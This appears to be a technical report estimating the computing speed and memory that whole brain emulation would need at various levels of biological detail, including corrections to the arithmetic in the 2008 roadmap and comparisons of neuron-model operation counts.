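# Compute and storage requirements of whole brain emulation at different levels of detail

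## Neurons, synapses and the units of computing

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic steps, which are to scan a brain's structure in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on suitable hardware. The more of the brain's workings the model has to track, the larger the computer it needs. Estimates start from the number of parts in the brain and the computation needed to update each one in the model.

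### The parts of a brain and their numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a single output fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's signal away. The voltage across the cell's membrane changes as protein pores called ion channels open and close, controlling the flow of charged atoms. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about two milliseconds that travels down the axon.

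The axon's branches meet other neurons at synapses. At most of these, an arriving spike releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and slightly raises or lowers its voltage. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with use. Long-term memory depends on those changes, so a model has to store at least one number for every synapse and keep updating it. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that an emulation with fixed synaptic strengths would probably resemble a severely confused person who can't form new memories.

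The usual count for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put about 16 billion of these in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The rest of the brain holds less than a billion. The total comes from counts of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains narrow the male average only to between 73 and 99 billion, and that five brains from elderly women, counted with the same technique, averaged 67 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but advised using it with caution. The disagreement matters little for computing purposes,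 because Goriely's full range, 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6.

Synapse totals are much less precise, with most estimates between 10^14 and 10^15. Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, so researchers estimate the total in one of two ways. The first is to multiply synapse density by volume. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre and treats it as constant across the cortex. The second is to multiply the average number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published averages from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. He also halves the product, reasoning that each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice, so totals can differ by a factor of two because of the counting convention alone.

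The most reliable synapse count covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. It is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, or roughly 10,000 for each of the 16 billion cortical neurons. The whole brain would have about 9 × 10^14 synapses if its other 70 billion neurons had as many each, and fewer than 2 × 10^14 if they had hardly any. Even the lower total exceeds the textbook value of 10^14 for the entire brain, which therefore looks too low. Learning also changes the number of synapses, so even a single brain has no fixed total.

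A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so firing rates determine how many synaptic events a model must handle. Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, recorded 1,854 neurons and small unseparated groups of neurons in 28 surgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes per second (hertz, Hz). A quarter fired below 0.8 Hz and a quarter above 5.0 Hz. The number of synaptic events depends on the mean rate, which a long tail of fast cells pulls well above the median. A log-normal distribution with those quartiles has a mean near 5 Hz.

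Such recordings probably overestimate mean firing rates, since an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reports that up to 90 percent of certain neuron types may be effectively silent in some areas. It gives a rate of about 0.5 Hz for the cerebellum's granule cells, which are roughly half of the brain's neurons, and cites an estimate of 0.16 Hz for the primate neocortex based on its available energy. Most studies reviewed in *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* report cortical means of 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, though a few report 4 to 7 Hz. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how each group's software detects and sorts spikes. A whole-brain mean between 0.1 and 5 Hz is consistent with these findings, and 1 Hz is a reasonable round number. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses,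 the full range implies 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

### Emulation, simulation and the brain's own noise

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those results, at some chosen level of description.

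Their formal version treats the brain as a state x that changes step by step. A rule f takes the present state and the inputs and yields the next state; a second rule g turns the state into output. A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a model whose outputs match only because someone has tuned G.

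Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Neuroscientists commonly use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural tissue, including networks wired by statistical rules rather than copied from an individual brain. The largest computer runs to date are simulations in this looser sense.

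Taken strictly, the formal definition of emulation would exclude brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the two histories no longer resemble each other, and no scan can capture a starting state exactly. Networks of only three neurons can be chaotic, so a brain very plausibly is too. If so, an emulation would eventually produce different spikes from the original, at different times.

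A brain put back into the same state twice would soon diverge from itself, because synapses transmit unreliably and the small numbers of molecules inside them fluctuate. It would still have the same memories and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict standard than exact replication, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's noise. The model's behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. Researchers can measure this noise as the variation between repeats of the same trial, and a model gains little from arithmetic far more precise than that.

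Small disturbances can affect behaviour, and experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. But noise can also tip a decision that one neuron can tip, so an emulation that sometimes decides differently is still doing something the original could have done. Errors that always point in the same direction are more worrying. If a model makes every synapse one percent too strong, the effect on any single spike might be smaller than the noise, but over hours it could still push the network into a state that the real brain never enters.

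### Units of speed and storage

This report measures computer speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.74 exaFLOP/s, or 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second.

Storage comes in bytes. One byte is eight binary digits, and a decimal number of ordinary precision takes four bytes. The larger units go up in steps of a thousand. Most of the examples here come from Zanichelli and colleagues:

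| Unit | Bytes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| kilobyte (KB) | 10^3 | 15–30 KB: one mouse neuron with its synapses, in a running model |
| megabyte (MB) | 10^6 | 4 MB: the strengths of a million synapses, at four bytes each |
| gigabyte (GB) | 10^9 | 288 GB: the memory of one Blackwell Ultra graphics processor |
| terabyte (TB) | 10^12 | 1–2 TB: a running model of a whole mouse brain |
| petabyte (PB) | 10^15 | 5.4 PB: El Capitan's fast memory |
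| exabyte (EB) | 10^18 | about 1 EB: a scan of a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution |
| zettabyte (ZB) | 10^21 | 2–2.8 ZB: a comparable scan of a human brain |

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a computer can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from or write to that memory. If a machine has plenty of capacity but too little bandwidth, its arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

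A simulation advances in steps, and the time step is the length of brain time that each one covers. A common choice is 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates for each second of brain time. Ion channels open in about that time, and the timing of spikes may matter to within 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, so using much longer steps risks losing information carried by spike timing. The slowdown factor is computer time divided by simulated time. At a factor of 1, the model runs in real time; at 100, one second of brain activity takes 100 seconds to compute; at 0.1, the model runs ten times faster than the brain.

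### Two formulas and a toy network

Two multiplications give a first estimate for a model of any size:

operations per second = number of elements × updates per second × operations per update

memory = number of elements × bytes per element

An element is anything the model tracks, such as a neuron or a synapse. If a model has several kinds of element, each kind gets its own line and the results are added together. The first formula gives the computing speed needed to run the model in real time, and dividing that by the slowdown factor gives the speed needed for any other pace.

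A toy network of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each has a million synapses. Suppose the simulation uses a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second, and that each step takes five operations per neuron and two per synapse. Updating the neurons then takes 1,000 × 10,000 × 5 = 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Updating the synapses takes 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, 400 times as much. A processor that sustained 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s on these updates would run the network about 10 times slower than real time.

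If each synapse needs four bytes for its strength, four for its present activity and two for the address of the neuron it acts on, a million synapses take 10 MB. The neurons add only 20 KB, at 20 bytes each. If the processor has to read all 10 MB at every time step, running the network in real time requires a bandwidth of 100 GB per second, even though the network is only about a hundred-millionth the size of a human brain.

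Firing rates affect the middle term of the first formula, because a program can wait to update a synapse until a spike reaches it. At a mean rate of 1 Hz, each synapse then needs one update per second instead of 10,000, and the synapses' share falls from 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^6 FLOP/s, which is less than the neurons need. Two estimates based on the same facts about a brain can therefore differ by a factor of thousands in the synapses' share, depending on how the program schedules updates.

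### Why nobody knows how much detail is enough

Using either formula requires deciding what the elements are. This is easy for an ordinary computer. An emulator tracks the bits in the original machine's memory and ignores the currents in its transistors, because the logic does not depend on their details. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that large-scale events follow their own rules and are unaffected by most of what happens at smaller scales. Lasers also have this property, but turbulent fluids do not, so predicting them requires following the small eddies as well as the large ones. Whole brain emulation assumes that there is a scale, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, below which the details can be left out. If there is no such scale, a model that omits the smaller scales cannot be an emulation.

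Experiments will have to determine how much detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the 2008 roadmap, participants settled on a range from networks of spiking neurons, through models of branches and ion channels, to models that also include chemical concentrations within each branch. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. These were the hunches of a small group, and the biological evidence is mixed. Dendrites combine their inputs nonlinearly, so part of a neuron can behave like a small network, and a model with one voltage per neuron may well miss this. About 200 chemical species help change a synapse's strength, but many of them may perform the same few basic functions.

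Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as an open question, and say the importance of several proteins, signalling chemicals and non-neuronal cells is poorly understood. Researchers could test this by modelling one brain at several levels of detail and checking which models behave as the brain does. Few datasets allow this, because researchers have rarely recorded the activity and mapped the wiring of the same individual's brain. Even a model that matches the recorded activity may be wrong, because quite different parameter settings can produce the same activity.

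Modeling the brain at the finest level would avoid the guess, and it would be easier in one respect, because the physics of molecules is better understood than the workings of brain regions. The obstacle is the number of elements. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10^11 neurons and divide each into about 10,000 compartments, roughly one per synapse, which gives 10^15 elements. Each compartment is a short piece of the neuron with a single voltage. Adding chemistry means tracking several concentrations in every compartment, and each concentration represents many separate molecules. The time step is also 10 to 1,000 times shorter once the model follows individual channels and enzymes.

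Dividing each of the toy network's 1,000 neurons into 1,000 compartments and tracking 100 chemicals in each compartment gives 10^8 elements. With a time step ten times shorter, these elements require 10^13 updates per second, 1,000 times as many as the original neurons and synapses together.

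## Compute and memory at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom applied these two multiplications to a human brain at eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. Level 1, the coarsest, treats the brain as a few hundred functional modules, in the manner of early AI programs. Level 2 replaces the modules with brain regions and the connections between them. Level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 is the first to include individual neurons and their spikes.

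Each level after that includes everything in the one before it. Level 5 adds the voltage and ion channels of each compartment, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules (metabolites), and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together, and level 9 adds their positions inside the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 adds quantum interactions. A question mark in the table means Sandberg and Bostrom gave no firm figure.

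| Level | Elements | Bytes per element | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per element per step | Steps per second | Total FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Functional modules | 100–1,000? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain regions | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | 3? | 0.00003 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
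| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 synapses | 8 | 8,000 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments × 10 variables | 1 | 10,000 | 10^3 "per ms per compartment" | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 10^2 metabolites | 1 | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites | 1 | 10^7 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
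| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins × 10 states | 1 | 10^8 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Positions of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites × 100 states or locations | 1 | 10^9 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | about 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules | quantum bits | ? | quantum bits | 10^13–10^20 | ? |

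At level 4, each synapse takes eight bytes, four for the address of the neuron it connects to and four for the synapse's state. With 10^15 synapses, the total is 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. At level 10, each molecule takes 31 bytes, nearly all of them for its position and velocity.

Finer detail increases the required computing speed far more than the required memory. Between levels 3 and 10, memory grows by about 13 orders of magnitude and operations per second by 28. The increase in the number of elements accounts for 12 of those 28 orders, and the extra work of updating each element accounts for another 3. The other 13 come from the time step, which shrinks from ten milliseconds to a millionth of a nanosecond. A shorter time step needs no extra memory, because the computer overwrites the same stored values at each update.

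### Rows that do not add up

Most of the speed totals follow from their inputs, but those for levels 4 and 5 do not. Workshop participants thought these two levels were among the most likely to be sufficient for whole brain emulation.

At level 4, performing ten operations for each of 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second takes 10^19 FLOP/s. Performing ten operations for each neuron instead takes 10^15 FLOP/s. The published figure of 10^18 matches neither. It would be right for one operation per synapse per step, as at level 3, or for ten operations on each of 10^14 synapses. A program that updated synapses only when spikes arrived would need about 10^16 FLOP/s, assuming a mean firing rate of 1 Hz and ten operations per synaptic event. The published figure is therefore best read as a rough middle value.

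At level 5, the phrase "per ms" conflicts with the printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s. A thousand operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments comes to 10^21 FLOP/s, while the printed total requires a thousand operations per time step of 0.1 milliseconds. The per-millisecond reading has better support, because Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which are the usual equations for a compartment's ion channels, at between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

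Sandberg and Bostrom describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. A factor of ten hardly mattered for their forecasts, because it moved a date by only about five years. It matters more to someone planning a machine, because El Capitan's 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s would meet the published estimate for level 4, but 10^19 FLOP/s would take six such computers.

The arithmetic for level 6 is correct, but its inputs are questionable. The total is a thousand times that of level 5. A factor of ten comes from the number of compartments, which rises from 10^15 to 10^16 with no stated reason. (Level 5 has 10^16 state variables, so that figure may have been copied as the compartment count by mistake.) The remaining factor of 100 arises because a thousand operations update a whole compartment at level 5, but only a single concentration from level 6 onward. If a few thousand operations could update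 all hundred concentrations in a compartment, and there were still 10^15 compartments, level 6 would need a few times 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^25.

The multiplication in the memory column is also correct, but some of the byte counts are too small. Level 4 has 10^11 neurons, but its four-byte addresses can distinguish only about 4.3 billion. The addresses at levels 2 and 3 are also too short, though one more byte would be enough in each case. Level 5 leaves out the wiring, so it seems to need little more memory than level 4. It also allows only one byte per variable, which limits each variable to 256 values. With four bytes per variable and the wiring from level 4 included, level 5 would take about 48,000 terabytes instead of 10,000.

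The largest error is in an appendix to the roadmap, in a row for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each. Every compartment has four variables and ten parameters at one byte each, so the total should be 1.4 × 10^16 bytes, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The roadmap gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is too large by a factor of exactly 10^11, the number of neurons, so someone probably multiplied by that number twice. The printed figure is also more than four times the memory that the roadmap allows for tracking every molecule in the brain. The correct value, 14 petabytes, is close to the main table's 10 petabytes for level 5. The same row gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on 1,200 operations per compartment. If those operations are per millisecond, as in the main table, the result should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

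Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the misprint, giving 1.12 × 10^28 bits as the upper end of the roadmap's storage estimates. They give its range for computing speed as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which stops at level 9 and leaves out the estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for single molecules.

### Two simpler models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues based their own estimates on two models, both simple by the roadmap's standards. The first uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a single voltage that drifts back towards its resting value and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. The effect of an arriving spike rises and fades smoothly. The second model divides each neuron into five compartments, all governed by the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses become temporarily weaker or stronger with repeated use.

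The second model belongs at level 5, but the roadmap's version of that level has 10,000 compartments per neuron. At 1,200 operations per millisecond per compartment, simulating 86 billion neurons with five compartments each takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, excluding synapses. The roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The compute estimate therefore depends heavily on whether five compartments are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues think that two to five will often capture the interaction between a cell's body and its dendrites, but they warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

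*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website accompanying the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that emulating a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s). This matches level 4 of the roadmap with every synapse updated at every step.

The printed report gives lower figures for computing speed than the website. It estimates that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, in line with the website's figure. But they would need only 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 30 to 400 times less than the website's figure.

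The likely explanation is again how the program schedules its updates. Ten exaFLOP/s divided among 86 billion neurons is about 10^8 operations per second per neuron, roughly what it takes to update several thousand synapses 10,000 times a second. The lower figures are consistent with a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the total by several orders of magnitude, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley compartments still update at every step. They add that the reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of the spikes itself takes a lot of computation.

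In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons converts the website's figures into hardware requirements. He estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors. Each would need 50 to 150 gigabytes of memory and 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which current chips can provide. He still expects the model to run slower than real time, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data.

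Neither of the 2025 models includes long-term changes in synaptic strength, so neither could form new memories. Both also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. By that standard, a model that fits on 20,000 processors would not be an emulation, so his figure is better taken as a minimum. If the missing parts required one more four-byte number for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, they would add 0.4 to 4 petabytes, possibly more than the whole model takes now.

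### The body and its surroundings

An emulated brain also needs sensory input and something to control. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body and environment, which let the emulation function, from convincing ones, which it could hardly tell from real ones. Simulating an adequate body takes little compute. Even before 2008, a model with 200 rigid bones, muscles and some neural control ran on an ordinary workstation, and game software could already supply a usable environment with sight and sound.

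Simulating realistic soft tissue takes more computation. One simulation of 30 muscles in the arm and shoulder took 240 seconds per frame on a processor running at a few gigaFLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom multiply this by 20 to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles, and estimate a requirement on the order of a hundred teraFLOP/s (10^14 FLOP/s). Assuming a processor speed of three gigaFLOP/s and 30 frames per second, the same method gives about 430 teraFLOP/s.

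Vision accounts for most of the computation needed to simulate a convincing environment. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 518 to 1,037 teraFLOP/s for realistic interactive graphics. They consider it too high, since a simulated eye needs only the light that would fall on its receptors, with fine detail at the centre of gaze. Sound needs up to 16 teraFLOP/s for a room two metres on each side, and the sense of balance needs almost no computation. Their total for all the senses is several hundred teraFLOP/s.

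Simulating the body and environment together would take at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons. This is negligible only because the brain model needs so much more compute. At level 3, the body and environment would need about as much compute as the brain, and they could add a tenth to the compute for a level 4 model that updates its synapses only when spikes arrive.

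These figures are for the mechanics of a generic body. Zanichelli and colleagues report a disagreement over whether a faithful emulation would need a copy of the person's original body. The case for copying it is that people learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight, and that hormones constantly influence mood and drives. The case against is that people lose limbs and have organs replaced without becoming someone else. Sandberg and Bostrom think simple models of hormones and nutrients might be enough. If so, the body's chemistry would add little to the total.

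### How much detail experts expect to need

The 2007 participants settled on levels 4 to 6 in the table. Across these levels, the computing requirement rises from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, while memory rises only from 8,000 to a million terabytes. The choice of level therefore affects the computing requirement far more than correcting the arithmetic does.

Fiala argued that an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that contributes to the brain's computation, including ion channels, the molecules that relay signals inside a cell, the adaptation of proteins, and randomness in synaptic transmission. Other participants thought an emulation would need level 5 even to capture individuality.

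Fiala's list is a good reason to include the effects of these mechanisms, but a model might do that without tracking the chemicals themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simplified rule could replace a synapse's chemistry if it reproduced the effects on signals and on the synapse's strength. Random transmission is an easy case, since a program can randomly decide whether each spike gets through. If such rules work for the other mechanisms too, the model can stay at level 4 or 5 with somewhat more elaborate synapses. If they don't, the next plausible level tracks concentrations but not individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could track only minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of cells in the cortex, instead of single neurons.

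They also expect the requirement to fall with experience. The first emulations may need extra detail because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. The two participants who thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first expected most of a mature emulation to run at level 4 or 5.

A second workshop brought together about thirty researchers in 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records individual opinions on the level of detail, but no vote. Michael Andregg, who works on computing hardware, suggested that emulation might be easier than people assume if simulating circuits is enough. He added that most estimates neglect the overhead of communication between parts of the model.

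Three neuroscientists at the meeting thought the usual models leave out something important. Renaud Jolivet pointed to glia, which he said make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. He argued that glia contribute to computation and change their structure over time, and that the field has no computational models of what they do. None of the table's eleven levels has a separate entry for glia, so his argument doesn't favour any particular level. If glia matter, they add elements at whichever level the modeller chooses, and without a model nobody can say how many operations each element would need.

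Barry Bentley argued that some signals travel between neurons outside synapses. In the worm *C. elegans*, he said, synapses directly connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. This is limited evidence, since two neurons can also fire together because a third one drives both or because a chain of synapses links them. His stronger evidence is that most of the worm's receptors for signalling chemicals are on cells that have no synapse from the cells releasing those chemicals. A wiring diagram alone would miss such signals, but a model could perhaps represent them with one concentration for each small region of tissue, which would take far less compute and memory than tracking every chemical in every compartment.

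Dmitri Chklovskii proposed that a neuron acts as a feedback controller, adjusting its output to influence the inputs it later receives, and that it can learn to do this from local information. If he is right, the usual spiking models use the wrong equations, and adding chemical detail would not necessarily correct them. The correct equations might still need only a few variables per neuron.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes settling such choices by functional tests. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2008, which was to build a reference model at the finest possible resolution and then simplify it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Their estimates of the computing power needed limit how large that reference model could be. At its full rated speed, El Capitan could simulate about 17,000 neurons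 in real time at level 6 and 170 at level 8, but not even one at level 9.

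## How equations, time steps and number formats set the operation count

The estimates so far assume ten operations per synapse and about a thousand per compartment. These figures come from counting the arithmetic operations in a neuron model's equations. The count depends on which equations the modeller chooses, how the program solves them and how often. The number format hardly changes the count, but it affects the computing resources each operation needs and how small errors build up.

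### Counting the arithmetic in two neuron models

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one equation and one rule:

τ dV/dt = RI − V

if V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to its resting value

V is the membrane voltage, measured from rest. I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance, so under a constant current the neuron would settle at the voltage RI. The time constant τ determines how quickly it gets there. The −V term is the leak. Without it, a neuron would keep any voltage it gained until it next fired, which real neurons don't do, according to *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, a guide to the widely used simulation program NEST.

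A computer advances V in steps of length Δt. The simplest method, forward Euler, assumes that the present rate of change holds for the whole step:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) × (RI − V)

If the program calculates Δt/τ beforehand, each update takes four floating-point operations (two multiplications, a subtraction and an addition) plus a comparison with the threshold. *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) uses a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a threshold of 20 millivolts. With those values and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, each update closes one percent of the gap between V and RI. A current that would eventually bring V to 40 millivolts makes the neuron fire after about 7 milliseconds, or roughly 70 updates.

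The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no threshold rule. Its spikes come from equations for the ion channels, given here in the form used by Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*:

C dV/dt = −G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) − G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) − G_L (V − V_L) + I

dz/dt = α_z(V) (1 − z) − β_z(V) z, for z = m, h and n

C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per unit of voltage. The first three terms on the right are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each is a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current stops flowing. m, h and n are the fractions of gates of each type that are open. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open, which gives the factor m³h. A potassium channel conducts only when four n gates are open, which gives n⁴. Gates open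 at a rate α and close at a rate β, and both rates depend on voltage through exponentials, such as β_m = 4 exp(−(V + 65)/18).

One Euler update requires computing six rates, each with an exponential. If an exponential takes ten operations, the rates take about 80 operations, the three gates 18 and the voltage 18, for a total of about 115. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, makes the same assumption about exponentials and arrives at 120. At ten steps per millisecond, his count gives 1,200 operations per millisecond, which also appears in the roadmap's appendix.

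### The disputed price of a millisecond

Izhikevich compared eleven models in this way, using forward Euler throughout and the longest step he thought gave reasonable accuracy. Six of them show the range:

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per step | Step (ms) | Operations per ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | one voltage, with a reset | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | one voltage that accelerates towards a spike | 7 | 1 | 7 |
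| Izhikevich | voltage and a recovery variable, with a reset | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | voltage and a recovery variable, including the spike's shape | 18 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Morris–Lecar | voltage, with calcium and potassium channels | 60 | 0.1 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | voltage and three kinds of gate | 120 | 0.1 | 1,200 |

His own model consists of two equations, dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I and du/dt = a(bv − u). When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets v and adds a constant to u. With suitable parameters, the model reproduces all 20 firing patterns on his list, including bursts and gradual slowing under steady input. He called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron one of the worst models to use in simulations because it produces so few of these patterns, but modellers still use it widely. The standard benchmark network described in *Constructive community race* (2025)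 uses such neurons to represent four cortical layers and reproduces irregular firing at plausible rates for each population. That is good evidence about average activity, but an emulation would also have to reproduce how particular cells respond.

By Izhikevich's figures, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 90 times as many operations as his own. A factor of ten comes from its shorter time step and only a factor of nine from the extra work in each update. *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (Skocik and Long, 2014) instead compares the models at the time step each needs for an accurate solution, using three different solvers. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least computation, but the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models were about equal.

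The reset is one reason for the disagreement. If a step overshoots the moment when v reaches 30, both v and u restart from slightly wrong values, and the error in u carries over into the next cycle. Izhikevich's model therefore needs steps much shorter than one millisecond if spike times matter. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it already takes 130 operations per millisecond.

The other reason is that a program can store the Hodgkin-Huxley rates in a table indexed by voltage, as Hodgkin and Huxley suggested in 1952. Looking up the rates cuts an update from 115 operations to around 36, or 360 per millisecond. Izhikevich's model would need as many operations per millisecond with a step of about 0.036 milliseconds.

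In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (2017), Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero measured processor time instead of counting operations. They compared each model with a reference run that used steps of 0.0001 milliseconds. With Euler steps of 0.05 milliseconds and a neuron firing at 70 Hz, the Hodgkin-Huxley spikes stayed almost exactly on time for a second. Over the same second, the timing error in Izhikevich's model grew to nearly a whole interval between spikes, about 14 milliseconds. The same group's later comparison, *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), ranked Izhikevich's model as needing the most computation and the Hodgkin-Huxley model without tables as the most efficient. The group found that tables introduce errors of their own, so it disagreed with Skocik and Long as well.

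The 2017 tests used neurons firing 70 to 120 times a second, whereas the brain's mean rate is probably nearer once a second. Reset errors occur once per spike, so the tests probably overstate the penalty for Izhikevich's model in a whole-brain simulation. They also measure only how accurately a program solves a model's equations, and a model can describe a neuron poorly even when its equations are solved perfectly.

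If all three models use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating 86 billion neurons, not counting synapses, takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with leaky integrate-and-fire equations, 10^16 with Izhikevich's and 10^17 with Hodgkin and Huxley's. The choice of equations then changes this figure by a factor of 30, compared with 300 in the original table.

### Better solvers

Forward Euler is often a poor choice for the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, which is linear between spikes and so can be solved exactly. Over one step, V decays by the fixed factor e^(−Δt/τ), which the program computes once at the start. Each update then takes two multiplications and an addition, fewer operations than Euler, and its only error is from rounding.

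This exact integration also works when incoming currents rise and fade smoothly. Morrison and colleagues describe a neuron by three numbers, two for the synaptic current and one for the voltage, and multiply them by a fixed matrix at each step, which takes about ten operations. Because the equations are linear, the effects of separate spikes add up, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses of one kind still needs only those three numbers. Each synaptic event takes one addition, of the synapse's strength to a running total for the step when the spike takes effect. The method is no longer exact if the current through a synapse also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage.

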